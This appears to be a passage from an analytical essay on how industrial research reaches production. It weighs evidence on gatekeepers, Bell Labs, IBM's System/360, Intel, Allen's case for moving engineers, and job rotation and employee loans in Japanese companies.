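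Nearly all the difference in retention was among younger engineers. Of the engineers under 30, 11 of the 13 who had worked for a gatekeeper stayed, compared with 25 of the 49 who had not. Among those over 35, having worked for a gatekeeper made little difference.

Gatekeeping itself may not be why the young engineers stayed. Those who stayed had talked more with their immediate supervisors and department heads than those who left. Once Katz and Tushman took these conversations into account, knowing whether the supervisor was a gatekeeper did not improve their predictions of who would stay. The five teams in which an ordinary member was the gatekeeper also kept only 58 percent of their younger engineers, about the same as teams with no gatekeeper. A supervisor who makes time for new staff might keep just as many of them without having outside contacts.

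Promotion followed a similar pattern. Among engineers aged 27 to 32 at the start, 41 percent of those under gatekeepers had reached management, compared with 17 percent of the others. Neither working on a highly rated project nor having a boss who was later promoted made a difference. But Katz and Tushman could not assign engineers to supervisors at random, and they acknowledge that gatekeepers may have attracted or received the most promising ones. The gatekeepers' group had only 17 engineers, so a few ambitious recruits would be enough to change the result.

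### Whether the gatekeepers caused the higher ratings

Success may turn people into gatekeepers. Engineers on a project that is going well are invited to speak elsewhere, and colleagues ask them how they did it, so they talk more with people both outside and inside the lab. In the companion paper, Katz and Tushman say they cannot tell whether communication raises performance or performance raises communication, and they guess that both happen. But the better research and technical service projects did not have more gatekeepers, as they should have if success generally produced them.

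Managers might also have put their best supervisors in charge of the most promising development projects. Katz and Tushman found that projects with and without gatekeepers did not differ significantly in their members' age, education or time on the project, but none of these measures how good the supervisor was. They also note that every gatekeeper had been on the project for about two years or more, which they take as a sign that contacts inside a group need time to develop.

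The ratings could have favoured projects with gatekeepers, because seven of the nine raters were department managers, and a manager may think better of a project he often hears about. Katz and colleagues (1990), using the same records, found that in development projects, engineers aged 27 to 35 talked to their department manager 8.5 times a month if their supervisor was a gatekeeper and 2.1 times if not. In technical service, those with gatekeeper supervisors also talked to their department manager about four times as often (10.9 conversations against 2.7), but projects with gatekeepers got no higher ratings, so familiarity alone cannot explain the development result.

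Katz and Tushman's papers on performance, careers and turnover all draw on this one laboratory and the same 15 weeks of contact records. Something unusual about the company, such as an especially able group of development supervisors, could have affected the results of all of them. Katz and colleagues warn that their 1990 findings may be peculiar to this organisation.

### Contact with the factory

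The managers judged technical performance, and nobody asked whether a factory had used the results. Cooperation with other parts of the company was only one factor they could consider.

The companion paper is more relevant to transfer because it covers conversations with marketing and manufacturing. Katz and Tushman had asked staff to mark whether each conversation was about solving a technical problem or about administration. Development projects with more problem-solving conversations with marketing and manufacturing got higher ratings. They also did better when many team members took part in these conversations rather than one or two. In contrast, a few people did most of the talking with outside consultants in the better development projects.

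The same development teams appeared to need go-betweens for the outside world but not for their own factories. Perhaps development engineers share enough of the company's vocabulary with production engineers to talk to them directly. Projects that are already succeeding may also move closer to production, which requires everyone on the team to talk to factory staff.

Katz and Tushman doubted that moving staff simply to increase communication across the company would improve projects. They thought it might be better to strengthen ties with particular people and departments, but they had not studied staff transfers.

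The 1990 follow-up adds a little evidence about such ties. Senior managers rated the current technical contribution of 18 engineers the company had promoted on the technical ladder. Those who had talked more with marketing, manufacturing and finance five years earlier got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.66). Conversations with other researchers, inside or outside the company, did not predict the ratings. Katz and colleagues suggest that the engineers with wider contacts may already have met the people who would later sponsor or use their work.

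## Liaisons, joint teams and moving researchers with their work, 1950s–1990

Katz and Tushman's managers could rate a project highly even if no factory ever used it. People who ran industrial laboratories needed their research to be used, and some had decided long before that paperwork would not achieve this. Bieber, who worked at Esso's research company, argued in *Technology transfer in practice* (1969) that people transfer technology, "not via organization charts or formal reports". He was answering a complaint that large corporate and federal laboratories wasted good research because it produced no commercial results.

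Most accounts of how American companies dealt with this problem before 1990 come from people like Bieber, who knew in detail how their own company worked but seldom had a different arrangement to compare it with.

### Barriers and bonds at Bell Laboratories

Bell Telephone Laboratories did research and development for AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, and a sister company, Western Electric, manufactured the equipment. A new device therefore had to pass from one company to the other before anyone could install it. Jack Morton worked on this transfer for much of his career. He joined Bell Labs in 1936, rose to vice-president of electronic technology and was still there when he died in 1971 (Sparks, *Jack Andrew Morton*). He led the development of the transistor from a research curiosity into a reliable product.

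Morton set out his thinking in a 1971 book, *Organizing for Innovation*. Two groups can have the same management or different managements, and they can work in the same place or in different places. Sharing a manager or a building creates a bond, and not sharing one creates a barrier. Morton's rule was to pair a barrier of one kind with a bond of the other. Bell Labs and Western Electric followed this pattern at three borders:

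| Border | Organisation | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Barrier: separate managers | Bond: shared laboratory buildings |
| Development and manufacturing | Barrier: separate companies | Bond: Bell Labs groups inside Western Electric factories |
| Main laboratories and factory groups | Bond: both belonged to Bell Labs | Barrier: different sites |

At Allentown, Pennsylvania, where Western Electric made transistors, a Bell Labs engineer could walk to the production line whenever a batch failed. The factory manager could ask for his help but could not order him to abandon his own project, because they worked for different companies. Sharing a building kept the two groups talking, and having separate bosses probably kept immediate production problems from taking up all the engineer's time.

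The rule agrees with Allen's finding that distance and departmental borders each reduce communication, since it prevents both barriers from being present at once. But nobody compared Bell Labs with a similar company that had ignored the rule, and few companies were similar, because a monopoly could wait longer for results. The rule also does nothing to ensure that a laboratory sends the right technology to the factory. Bell Labs ran the millimetre-wave project that went unused for 30 years. In *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip*, Riordan (2006) blames Morton for failing to see the potential of putting many components on one chip, and describes him as so intimidating that his mistakes went unchallenged.

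Bell Labs later relied less on barriers. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate who spent decades there, wrote that about half of the researchers had come to work full-time in partnership with colleagues from other parts of AT&T. Wright's *Looking sideways* quotes his description of research managers who used to look up and down the hierarchy and now spent most of their time looking sideways. The share of researchers in partnerships measures effort and doesn't show whether anyone used the results.

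### How IBM's laboratories shared System/360

Around 1960, IBM's development groups were too loyal to their own factories. Each group had close ties to the people who made and sold its computers, and competed with the other groups for customers. None of IBM's first six transistor computers could run programs written for any of the others. The small 1401 made up a quarter of all the stored-program computers installed by the end of 1961, but customers who outgrew it had to rewrite all their programs.

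*Technology Transfer*, a case study by Pugh, a historian who had worked at IBM, describes how the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., separated development from manufacturing, sales and service in May 1959 and put it under one executive, Vincent Learson. The usual advice is to bring development closer to the factory, but Watson loosened those ties so that the laboratories would start to cooperate with each other.

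In October 1961 Learson set up a task force called SPREAD, with eleven representatives from research, development and marketing, to plan a single line of computers. John Fairclough came from IBM's laboratory at Hursley in England with the idea of using a control store, a small, very fast memory that holds the signals needed to make a computer's circuits carry out each program instruction. Two computers with quite different circuits can run the same program if each has suitable entries in its own control store.

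Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University had proposed microprogramming in 1951, when no memory was both cheap and fast enough for it. Fairclough's group at Hursley began experimenting with it after 1957. IBM rejected the product they designed, so anyone calculating Hursley's transfer rate in 1960 would have counted the project as a failure. But the work convinced Fairclough that control stores were affordable, and the task force adopted them.

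Engineers at two IBM laboratories in New York State, Endicott and Poughkeepsie, then found an unplanned use for the control store. While writing software that let a new machine imitate the 1401, they tried adding a few entries to the control store to speed up the software. This worked so well that they kept adding entries until they needed no software at all. The technique, which they called emulation, spread quickly to other IBM laboratories, including Hursley, where Fairclough used it in the computer his group was designing. When IBM announced the System/360 line in April 1964, all but the largest model offered emulation, and customers ordered more than a thousand systems in four weeks.

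The representatives on SPREAD resembled liaisons, but they could commit the whole company to a technology, whereas Carla, in the dishwasher company, can only carry questions between Ana and the heater team. Ralph Gomory, IBM's director of research, explained in *Technology Development* (1983) why the company liked task forces. Senior people in a sales organisation have usually done the jobs below them, but in a technical organisation the person with the power to decide often lacks the detailed knowledge. A small group of trusted experts can investigate and report its reasoning to that person.

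IBM also had to teach more factories to make its new circuits, and it sent the manufacturing technology to plants in Vermont and France. Pugh writes that knowledgeable staff always went with it. This shows that IBM's managers thought such staff were necessary, but with no exceptions to compare, we cannot know how a transfer would have gone without them. System/360 was also an unusual case because IBM's future depended on it, and a laboratory with a modest improvement to offer cannot expect the president to reorganise the company to support it.

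### Eighteen IBM projects, including failures

In 1979, Hirsh Cohen, Seymour Keller and Donald Streeter published a study of 18 IBM projects that were meant to move from research into development. Its main strength was that it included projects that had failed. Even if every successful project had an enthusiastic champion, that wouldn't show that champions helped, because the failed projects may have had them too.

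The three men ranked the factors that had affected transfer. According to O'Reilly's textbook *Managing Research, Development, and Innovation*, they put the researchers' need to understand the main technology fully at the top. They ranked overlap between research and development work and the presence of an advocate lower.

This ranking suggests that transfer takes more than bringing people together. If Ana does not know that the metal must be warm, she can move to the factory and still dip cold metal, and the coating will peel. Szulanski's later results also support this, since uncertainty about why a practice worked was the second-largest barrier in his model. However, researchers can also come to understand their own technology by moving. Ana might learn that the metal must be warm only when a heater engineer does the job differently.

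Gomory gives examples of how much researchers may still not understand about a device after it works in the laboratory. In one, a magnetic memory, tiny "bubbles" had to jump between pieces of metal. The memory had to work even if, in a factory, the gap between the pieces was 15 percent off, the thickness of the layers 5 percent off and the magnetic field 8 percent off. Gomory thought that a working device might need another couple of years of redesign before anyone could manufacture it. This is a good argument for overlap, because a researcher who moves on as soon as the prototype works leaves most of that redesign to people who know less about the device.

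Eighteen projects are too few to settle the order of the factors. Suppose nine had succeeded and nine had failed, and that seven of the successes but only three of the failures had an advocate. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15 percent of the time. Hindsight can also distort the comparison, because people who know that a project failed can easily conclude that the researchers had not understood the technology, while the same gaps in understanding in a successful project may look like details that somebody sorted out later.

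### Why Gomory wanted people to move around

Gomory believed that an invention happens when knowledge of a need and the knowledge to meet it "come together in one head". This is difficult in a large company. Customers want faster computers, and after several steps somebody asks a ceramics specialist for a material with a lower dielectric constant, which lets signals travel faster. The specialist may be more interested in ceramics than in computers. Gomory thought that writing the requirement down often makes matters worse, because the specialist cannot ask a document what is really important.

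His remedy was to move people around, so that researchers know what development is like and developers know what people do with their product. He said this would get round the difficulty "to some extent".

He also told a story about an IBM-style manufacturing problem, without naming the part or the plant. Only about 6 percent of the parts coming off a production line worked, although nobody could find anything seriously wrong with the process. When engineers took the production workers' places and followed the same steps, about 60 percent of the parts worked. The workers had never learned to be precise enough. They sometimes put a screwdriver into a hole that a later step used for positioning, or touched a surface that something later had to stick to.

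The engineers had to work on the line only briefly to show that the process was sound, and the workers then needed training. Such a short assignment takes less of the engineers' time than a permanent transfer, and it might have been enough for the heater team too.

IBM also used joint programs in the 1980s. Researchers and development engineers worked to a shared plan before a technology was ready to hand over, so that both sides had a stake in it. The researchers could contribute without leaving the laboratory permanently.

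### Roberts's three kinds of bridge

Edward Roberts, a colleague of Allen's at MIT, sorted the ways of transferring research to its users into personal, organisational and procedural bridges. Personal bridges are people who move between the two groups or work together. Organisational bridges are posts or units responsible for the transfer. Procedural bridges are steps both sides agree to take, such as planning a project jointly.

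Roberts lectured on transfer at an international seminar that L. F. Biritz, an official of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, attended and wrote up. The devices that Biritz (1981), in *Aspects of Industrial Research and Development*, recorded from Roberts's lectures fit the three headings roughly as follows:

| Bridge | Devices |
|---|---|
| Personal | Staff from the receiving group join the laboratory before the transfer; researchers go on loan to the receiving group when the project moves |
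| Organisational | A visible and committed "transfer manager"; a project manager appointed early |
| Procedural | Early involvement of research managers; an economic analysis of the project; publicity for it inside the company |

Moving factory engineers into the laboratory and lending researchers to the factory solve different problems. A heater engineer who joins Ana's laboratory can warn her, while there is still time to change the recipe, that the factory's oven will never reach her baking temperature. Ana's loan to the factory helps with problems that appear only on the line. Companies seem to have neglected moves into the laboratory. Allen told the same seminar that in most companies hardly anybody moved into research from other departments.

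Roberts also distinguished between the people each bridge needs. The creative scientist has the idea, the "entrepreneur" is an enthusiast inside the company who pushes it, and the "sponsor" is a senior person in another function, such as sales or production, who helps the entrepreneur. Roberts considered entrepreneurs critical for getting results into use. In rare cases, one scientist moved with the project, first as its entrepreneur, then as its manager and finally as head of the new business.

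Those cases are rare partly because, as Roberts observed, many of the most productive scientists are neither courageous nor tenacious. Sending such a person to persuade sceptical factory staff may do the technology more harm than good. If Ana hates arguing, the company could send her to do the technical work and have Carla or a sponsor deal with the factory manager.

The lectures are uneven as evidence. Biritz recorded no figures for how often transfers succeeded with and without a loaned researcher or a transfer manager. Roberts's list of helpful conditions also includes pressure on the receiving unit from outside it, a clear target market, and an invention that does not require major changes in operations. A company that lends out a researcher may also be ordering the factory to cooperate, which makes it hard to tell which of the two caused a successful transfer.

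### Intel gives up the separate laboratory

Gordon Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneer of the chip industry, before he and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968. Andy Grove, who also left Fairchild for Intel, complained that at Fairchild "NOTHING made it from R&D to the customer", according to Chip History's *Intel's Founding Strategy*. Production engineers re-engineered what the laboratory gave them, and company politics stalled innovations.

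Grove was exaggerating, since Fairchild made the first commercial silicon mesa transistors and invented the planar process, on which practical integrated circuits depended, as Moore writes in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology in the Early Days of “Silicon Valley”*. Transfer probably became harder as the company grew. Moore later recalled that it became harder as the production engineers became more competent, because they wanted to work the process out again for themselves.

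Szulanski found the opposite problem, that receiving units knew too little to absorb a practice. Both problems can exist, because a factory needs some knowledge to use a new process but may trust only its own processes if it knows a great deal.

At Intel, Moore and Noyce had engineers develop new processes on the production line instead of in a separate development laboratory. A process that worked there already worked with the factory's equipment and staff, so nobody had to hand it over. Moore accepted that experiments and production would interfere with each other and that both would lose some efficiency, in order to avoid the losses of transferring a process from a laboratory to the factory.

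Doing research on the production line goes further than moving researchers with their work, because there is no separate lab to move them from. It also limits what they can try. Researchers can test a new way of etching silicon on a production line, but the line is unsuitable for ten years of work on a material it cannot handle. Xerox, by contrast, had put its Palo Alto Research Center far from the company's main operations. The center became famous for inventions in personal computing that other companies exploited.

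Intel's success is weak evidence that Moore was right to put researchers on the production line, because he made other important decisions at the same time. Chip History gives much of the credit to his choice of memory chips, which spread the cost of a design over a large market, and to his insistence on standard products when customers wanted custom circuits. There might be no account of a company that also put its researchers on the production line but chose the wrong product.

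### Contacts and referrals

Allen made a more general case for moving people. In his lecture slides, he calls the transfer of documents "at best, an auxiliary process" and describes the human mind as the best package for knowledge. People can move to another department, another place or both. He spoke on the subject to European research managers at a conference in Berlin in May 1990, and the revised talk became a working paper, *People and technology transfer* (Allen, 1990).

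Part of the argument is that people who move bring skills they could not have written down. But Allen also thought that a move keeps paying off after those skills are out of date, because of whom the person knows. His slides build this up in steps:

1. An engineer moves from group A to group B.
2. She stays in touch with colleagues in A.
3. When B has a problem that she cannot solve, she asks one of them.
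4. When a new colleague in B has a problem, she tells him whom in A to call and can introduce him.

A second engineer who makes the same move brings a different set of contacts. The fourth step matters most because it extends the benefit to people who have never moved. Suppose Ana joins the heater team permanently and stays in touch with eight people in the laboratory. Each of her ten new colleagues can reach any of the eight through her, so she connects 80 pairs of people. Before she came, most of them would not have known whom to ask.

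Ana's introductions are also more useful than a staff directory, because she knows which of two corrosion experts will answer a half-formed question and what the heater engineers mean by "stable". She can therefore reduce communication impedance as well as supply a telephone number. If she does this often enough, she becomes the heater team's gatekeeper to its own laboratory.

These contacts lapse as people leave or change subjects. If a fifth lapse each year, Ana's eight will fall to about four after three years, and the 80 pairs to about 40. A company that relies on referrals therefore has to keep moving people. Japanese manufacturers made routine rotation part of an engineer's career, and researchers have since tested rotation more directly.

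Allen's evidence for continuing contact came partly from Ireland, where he and his colleagues surveyed nearly all research and development establishments to find out how foreign technology entered the country. Biritz reports that the Irish international gatekeepers differed from other gatekeepers only in having worked in industry abroad, and that studying abroad did not have the same effect. Most of the successful ones kept strong contact with at least one gatekeeper in the country where they had worked. Their usefulness declined slowly after they came home, but conferences and visits could restore it.

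This supports the second and third steps well, though the border here was a national one. It is less clear that working abroad made these people gatekeepers, because engineers who take jobs in foreign countries may already be unusually good at making and keeping friends.

Allen reported that, within a company, communication between research and another department was directly proportional to the number of people who had moved there from research. He gave the example of finance. Practically nobody moved between finance and research, and the two often had trouble with each other.

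The causation could run the other way here too. Laboratories are more likely to send people to departments with which they already do a lot of business, and a large department can take more transferred researchers and has more people to talk to. Finance may get on badly with research because its job is to question the laboratory's budget. Separating these explanations would require following the same departments before and after somebody moved. Allen also counted conversations, not how often research results were put to use.

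### When a project changes hands

Allen considered a project most vulnerable during transitions. When a project leaves the laboratory, it may get new staff, a new manager, a new reporting line, a new location and a different kind of work that requires different knowledge. He warned that changing them all at once is "to court disaster". He recommended keeping some things the same while others change, letting the team grow gradually and shifting the reporting line in stages.

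Morton's rule, that each barrier should be offset by a bond, follows similar reasoning. A researcher who moves with the technology can provide the continuity. The building, the manager and the daily work change when the coating goes to the factory, but Ana is still working on it and remembers why she chose that baking temperature.

Allen compared how well transitions went when the engineers involved worked in the same place and when they worked apart. Transitions went better when the engineers worked in the same place, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. This significance level does not measure the size of the benefit. Managers may also have brought engineers together for the projects they cared about most, and given those projects more money and attention.

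Co-location can also be temporary, with engineers from both groups sharing a room for six months and then going back to their own departments. Allen's result supports bringing people together at the handover, and Ana's permanent transfer would be only one way to do that.

Engineers may even be able to do some of this communication through a computer-aided design (CAD) system. A study that David Robertson and Allen published in 1993 followed gas turbine designers who used one. According to the course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the researchers recorded what the designers did with the system on random days, about once a week for several months, and then counted the engineering changes after each design went to manufacturing. Designs by people who had communicated more through the system needed fewer changes (p < 0.02).

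Allen's explanation was that a drawing gives both sides something to point at. A designer and a production engineer who use the same word differently can still see that a wrench can't reach a bolt. A prototype serves the same purpose, and Allen's slides show one alongside product development and manufacturing engineering in the layout of BMW's research and engineering centre. The turbine study gives a reason to qualify his dismissal of documents, because a drawing is a document. Drawings seem to work better when people use them in a conversation than when one side sends them to the other and considers the matter closed. But designers who talked more through the system may have made fewer mistakes simply because they were more careful.

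### What the laboratory loses

When researchers move with their work, the number away from the laboratory at any time is the number of results transferred each year, multiplied by the number of researchers who go with each result and the number of years they stay away. A laboratory of 100 that transfers five results a year, and sends two researchers with each for two years, has 20 people away. It could halve that number by bringing them back after a year, or by sending one person with each result.

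Roberts thought that companies tend to move too many researchers along with their work. Development and commercialisation produce results that managers can see and measure, so they draw money and staff away from research. By the time a major product is on sale, most of the researchers may be working on it, and nothing new is on the way. Biritz cited Polaroid as an example. Roberts expected more trouble in industries with long research cycles, such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals, than in companies with many products at different stages. He proposed moving staff back into research once the product was finished.

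Researchers who move with their work may not want to go back, or may no longer fit in. Allen warns in his slides that specialists in project teams lose touch with the disciplines behind their work, and that a company that takes this to an extreme gradually erodes its technical base. The danger is greater when knowledge in the field changes quickly. A chemist who spends three years on dishwasher heaters may return to find her former colleagues using new instruments and working on new problems. But moving someone whose knowledge will soon be out of date seems most worthwhile while that knowledge is still new to the receiving group. The study that the Tuck School of Business describes found that transferring engineers and adopting an innovative technology reinforced each other only in units that had not used the technology before.

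A company can at least make the move less risky for the researcher. Phantom Works, the advanced research unit of the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas and later of Boeing, sent out teams to help business units adopt its most important technologies. A speaker in Tennessee Tech's *Issues in Technology Transfer and Knowledge Management* recalled that the unit promised these researchers they could always come back, since they were not production engineers by inclination. Phantom Works' rewards also depended on how much technology the business units judged it had transferred. This came closer to measuring a transfer rate than what most laboratories did, although a receiving group that evaluates a laboratory may reward small, convenient improvements over difficult ones.

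Some researchers take what they know to a competitor. IBM had made it easy to attach equipment to System/360, and other companies began to sell tape and disk drives that plugged into it. These companies often hired IBM staff to develop the drives. Alan Shugart left IBM for Memorex in 1969 and over the next few years persuaded more than a hundred IBM employees to join him.

In 1967 twelve employees left IBM's development laboratory in San Jose to start a company, and Pugh records that less than 18 months later it had a contract to supply disk drives that could replace IBM's. Departures like this are in some ways better evidence for Allen's argument than the transfers IBM arranged, because IBM's managers had not chosen promising projects or ordered anyone to cooperate, and they had good reason to want the knowledge to stay at IBM.

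## Engineer rotation in Japanese companies, 1980s–2000s

Japanese manufacturers in the 1980s had less reason than IBM to worry about engineers leaving for a competitor. Murakami (2009), in *Promotion of R&D Professionals in Japan*, cites a 1995 comparison in which 5.8 percent of Japanese research and development staff had changed firms, against more than 30 percent in each of the United States, Britain and Germany. Japanese engineers changed departments instead, and Western observers came to see this as one reason Japanese companies brought out new products so quickly.

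In 1985 Kiyonori Sakakibara and Eleanor Westney compared electronics companies in Japan and the United States. The Japanese engineers they described spent their first five to seven years doing research in a central laboratory, then moved to a division's laboratory to develop products, and became line managers several years later. The American companies had no typical career path. A Japanese engineer who left the central laboratory when his research was ready could take it with him. American researchers sometimes moved with a project too, but in Japan the move could be an ordinary career step.

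Rotation was linked to speed because of the way these companies developed products. According to Murakami, people from research, production, sales and service joined the team at the start, and the stages overlapped, so marketing staff could still ask for changes after development had begun. Overlapping saves little time if every question has to go to another department and back, but an engineer who has worked in several departments can answer some of them himself. If Ana had spent two years at the factory before she invented her coating, she would have known how hot the oven there gets.

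### How often engineers moved

Kusunoki and Numagami (1998), in *Interfunctional transfers of engineers in Japan*, checked the popular image of Japanese job rotation against data from one large, research-oriented manufacturer. They analysed how often engineers moved between functions, when in their careers they moved, and in what patterns. Aoshima (2008), in *Mobility of R&D Workers and Technological Performance*, describes the source as personnel data from the chemical industry and the main finding as frequent movement between departments. Company data don't rely on people's memories of when they moved, but one company's practices may not be typical.

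Kusunoki and Numagami suggested that these moves may help Japanese companies integrate the work of different functions. In an earlier paper, which Murakami summarises, they argued that engineers with broad experience can solve some coordination problems alone, before a manager has to bring people together. This is a reasonable reading of the pattern of moves, but it is still an inference. Testing it would require comparing products made by engineers who had moved a lot with those made by engineers who had not.

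Other data suggest that engineers did not rotate constantly. The 718 semiconductor engineers in Aoshima's sample had worked for an average of 19 years, in an average of 2.1 of nine possible kinds of department. Those who had moved had waited an average of nine years before moving. The count omits moves within a department and returns to an earlier one, but it is far lower than would be expected if engineers changed jobs every two or three years.

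*Basic Research on the Management of Technical Personnel* (Hidaka and Kobayashi, 2011), a review in Japanese, describes a survey of 14,444 engineering graduates of one leading university. The engineers moved infrequently and mainly to closely related departments, though older engineers had moved more often and to less closely related ones. *The Effects of R&D Engineers' Job Rotation* (Miyamoto and Tanaka, 2014) found that about half of 1,612 engineers in one transport-machinery group had never changed jobs inside their company.

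Rotation also occurred among American engineers. Murakami reports a 1993 comparison of engineers who had graduated from Tohoku University and from Carnegie Mellon. About 62 percent of the Japanese graduates had worked outside their main specialty, compared with 40 percent of the Americans.

Most moves went from research towards development. One study in Hidaka and Kobayashi's review found that the number of researchers dropped sharply after age 35, as people left basic research for other departments. Another found that drug companies tried to move people in this direction only, while chemical companies moved them both ways. The chemical companies were therefore bringing people into research from elsewhere, which Allen thought most companies neglected to do.

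### The cost in specialist depth

Aoshima studied engineers in the Japan Society of Applied Physics who answered a questionnaire in 1999, listing their jobs since 1965, their patent applications and their published papers. The patents and papers measured each engineer's output, but Aoshima had no comparable measure for groups because the engineers worked for many different companies.

After allowing for career length, engineers who had worked in more departments had slightly fewer patents (a weight of −0.07) and papers (−0.13). Among engineers who had moved at least once, those who had stayed longer in their first department had more patents (0.24) and papers (0.18), and the number of departments no longer made a difference.

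Aoshima attributes the pattern to early moves interrupting engineers who are still learning a specialty. Japanese companies often assigned recruits to work outside the field they had studied, so the recruits had a lot to learn. However, Aoshima acknowledges that companies may also have moved their weaker researchers out early. A third possibility is that factory work gives engineers less to publish. The pattern persisted among people who had spent at least half their careers in semiconductor design and development, which makes this third explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

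A company that wants its research used might accept fewer patents. If a researcher spends three years getting her heater coating to work on the production line, she will write fewer papers, but the factory may gain a better heater.

The same survey only partly supports Allen's argument that people who move can refer new colleagues to old ones. Engineers who had worked in more departments talked somewhat more with people in their former workplaces, partly because engineers who had never moved had no former workplace. These engineers did not rate colleagues in other departments as more important for solving problems, and they talked less with university researchers. Contacts seem to have lasted without becoming especially useful, although engineers may underrate colleagues whose advice they need only once a year.

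In the Japanese version of the paper (2005), Aoshima also compared engineers by the decade they joined their companies. Those who joined in the 1990s moved to a product division or factory at more than three times the rate of those who joined in the 1980s, and more than five times the rate of those from the 1970s. Japan's chip industry was losing ground to foreign competitors in these years, and Aoshima warns against expecting too much from early rotation. But a struggling company has other reasons to move people out of its laboratory, such as saving money on research.

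The comparison also complicates what observers admired in the 1980s, because many of the experienced engineers at that time had joined in the 1960s and 1970s, and those cohorts had moved latest in this sample.

Rotation suits some specialties better than others. A former head of personnel development at Nitto Denko, which makes adhesive tapes and optical films, told Hidaka and Kobayashi that the company moved its chemists often because their knowledge was useful in many products. It rarely moved specialists in testing and measurement, whose work required very deep expertise.

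### Who became a manager

Murakami surveyed eleven private and ten national laboratories in 1999 and analysed which researchers held management posts, taking into account age, qualifications and research performance. She also counted moves between basic research, applied research, development and design, and all other work.

| Laboratories | Researchers | Average moves after first post | Change in the odds of being a manager, per extra move |
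|---|---|---|---|
| National, mainly basic research | 133 | 0.5 | +2% |
| National, mainly applied research | 311 | 0.9 | +22% |
| Private, electrical and electronics | 308 | 1.2 | +54% |
| Private, pharmaceutical | 166 | 0.6 | +4% |

Only the electronics result is statistically significant. Murakami had predicted this, because a manager in an electronics company has to coordinate many functions to produce a copier or a computer. Drug development, by contrast, goes through separate stages, the first of which depends heavily on specialists. The explanation is plausible, but the pharmaceutical estimate is imprecise. A standard test of the difference between the industries gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the contrast could easily be due to chance.

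The electronics researchers' moves may not have caused their promotions, since a company may send an engineer to another department because it has already picked him for management. Sasaki, Takii and Wan (2012), in *Horizontal Transfer and Promotion*, found in Japanese personnel data that firms time promotions to coincide with sideways moves. Early selection for management could also explain why Aoshima's engineers reported faster promotion if they had worked in more departments. Later experiments could better separate the effect of a move from the reason for it.

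Miyamoto and Tanaka found that, in the transport-machinery group, engineers who had moved more often within their company reported slower promotion and had no more patents than the others. The company may have been transferring its weaker engineers between departments.

None of these studies measured how much of a central laboratory's output the divisions used. Kusunoki and Numagami described engineers' moves, Aoshima counted patents and papers, and Murakami recorded who had become a manager.

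Company-level evidence is no more encouraging. Sano and Kume (2015), in *An Exploratory Study of Personnel Mobility and On-the-Job Training*, found no significant relation between the share of staff a company moved internally and its profitability or ability to adapt to competition. Their figures cover all kinds of employees, so the study could have missed a benefit limited to research staff.

### Engineers on loan to other companies

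Japanese companies also send employees to work at other companies, temporarily or for good, a practice called *shukko*. For *Shukko (Employee Transfers) and Tacit Knowledge Exchange in Japanese Supply Networks* (2000), Lincoln and Ahmadjian interviewed managers at several electronics companies. They concluded that *shukko* was both a way to share knowledge, as the managers mostly described it, and a way for large companies to unload surplus staff on smaller ones, as critics in the Japanese press saw it.

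A manufacturer might send an engineer to a supplier's factory to help it meet a quality target, and the supplier might send one to the manufacturer to make sure a part would fit. Kono (2010) followed one case in the car industry over a long period and found that such "guest engineers" brought suppliers knowledge that the carmaker would otherwise have found hard to pass on.

Some employees moved to another company along with the technology. When one large electronics company shifted its international network business to a five-year-old affiliate, a number of its employees went too. Lincoln and Ahmadjian found employee transfers (*shukko*) most common between companies with shareholding ties. A company that owns part of its supplier shares the benefit when its engineer solves the supplier's problem, which makes the engineer's absence easier to justify.

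The effect on careers varied. In the electronics laboratories Murakami studied, the odds of being a manager were about a third as high for researchers who had been on loan, perhaps because they had missed chances to learn how their own company worked. In the transport-machinery group, engineers who had more postings outside the company reported faster promotion. The type of posting may explain the difference, since Murakami's loans included stays at universities and national laboratories, whereas a posting to an affiliate often gives an engineer a more senior job for a while. Companies may also save affiliate postings for their best people.

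### What made rotation affordable

A company that spends ten years broadening an engineer's experience needs him to stay long enough to use it, and long-term employment made that likely. According to Murakami, large Japanese companies also waited 10 to 15 years before singling out future senior managers from others hired in the same year. So an engineer who spent three of those years in a factory did not fall behind colleagues who stayed in the laboratory.

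Employers could order most of these moves. The Recruit Works Institute, in *An Introduction to Employee-Chosen Moves*, describes a bargain in which companies decided where people worked and promised them lifetime employment in return. Hidaka and Kobayashi cite the economist Higuchi's argument that Japanese companies had difficulty laying people off, so they used their wide freedom to reassign staff when demand changed. Some of the moves that visitors saw as training were probably made to avoid layoffs.

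According to *Job Rotation* (2015), an article in the personnel magazine *Works*, until about 1990 central personnel departments knew employees by sight and chose postings that would challenge them. Division managers have little reason to give up good engineers, so it helps if someone outside the division can insist on a transfer. Many companies then reorganised their divisions as semi-independent companies, which left fewer places for people to move to, and the personnel departments lost track of who worked where.

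The prospect of promotion to management gave engineers a reason to accept rotation. A 1991 comparison by the Japan Productivity Center found that Japanese engineers became more interested in management as they got older, while American engineers increasingly wanted to stay in research and development. Murakami notes that managers in Japanese companies making complex products had more authority and status than specialists, so a separate technical ladder had little appeal.

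### Where engineers change employers often

These conditions are hard to reproduce in a company with high turnover. Suppose a company moves engineers out of its laboratory after nine years, the average in Aoshima's sample. If 3 percent of its engineers leave the company each year, about 76 of every 100 recruits will still be there to move, compared with about 23 if 15 percent leave each year.

The second company could move people after two years, when 72 of the 100 remain. But Aoshima's results suggest that early moves lose the most expertise. The loss may be smaller for recruits with a doctorate in the subject they will work on, since they have already studied it for several years.

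Turnover also disrupts referrals, because both people have to stay at the company. The chance that an engineer and a former colleague will both be there three years later is 83 percent at the lower turnover rate and 38 percent at the higher rate.

Newcomers from other companies may also fit badly into a system that rewards people for knowing the company and its people. Aoshima found that engineers who had worked for more employers talked less with their immediate colleagues. In Murakami's electronics laboratories, people who had changed employers had about a fifth of the odds of being managers compared with those who had not, though only 22 people had changed employers. Sato (2017), in *The Relationship Between Changing Employers and Promotion in Internal Labour Markets*, found that this disadvantage was smaller at larger companies for people in technical and professional jobs.

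None of these researchers compared rotation in companies with high and low turnover, so the case against rotation in high-turnover companies rests mostly on this reasoning. The reasoning applies to rotation throughout a career. If a company lends one researcher to a factory for six months, she only needs to stay with the company for that long, and perhaps a little longer to answer questions.

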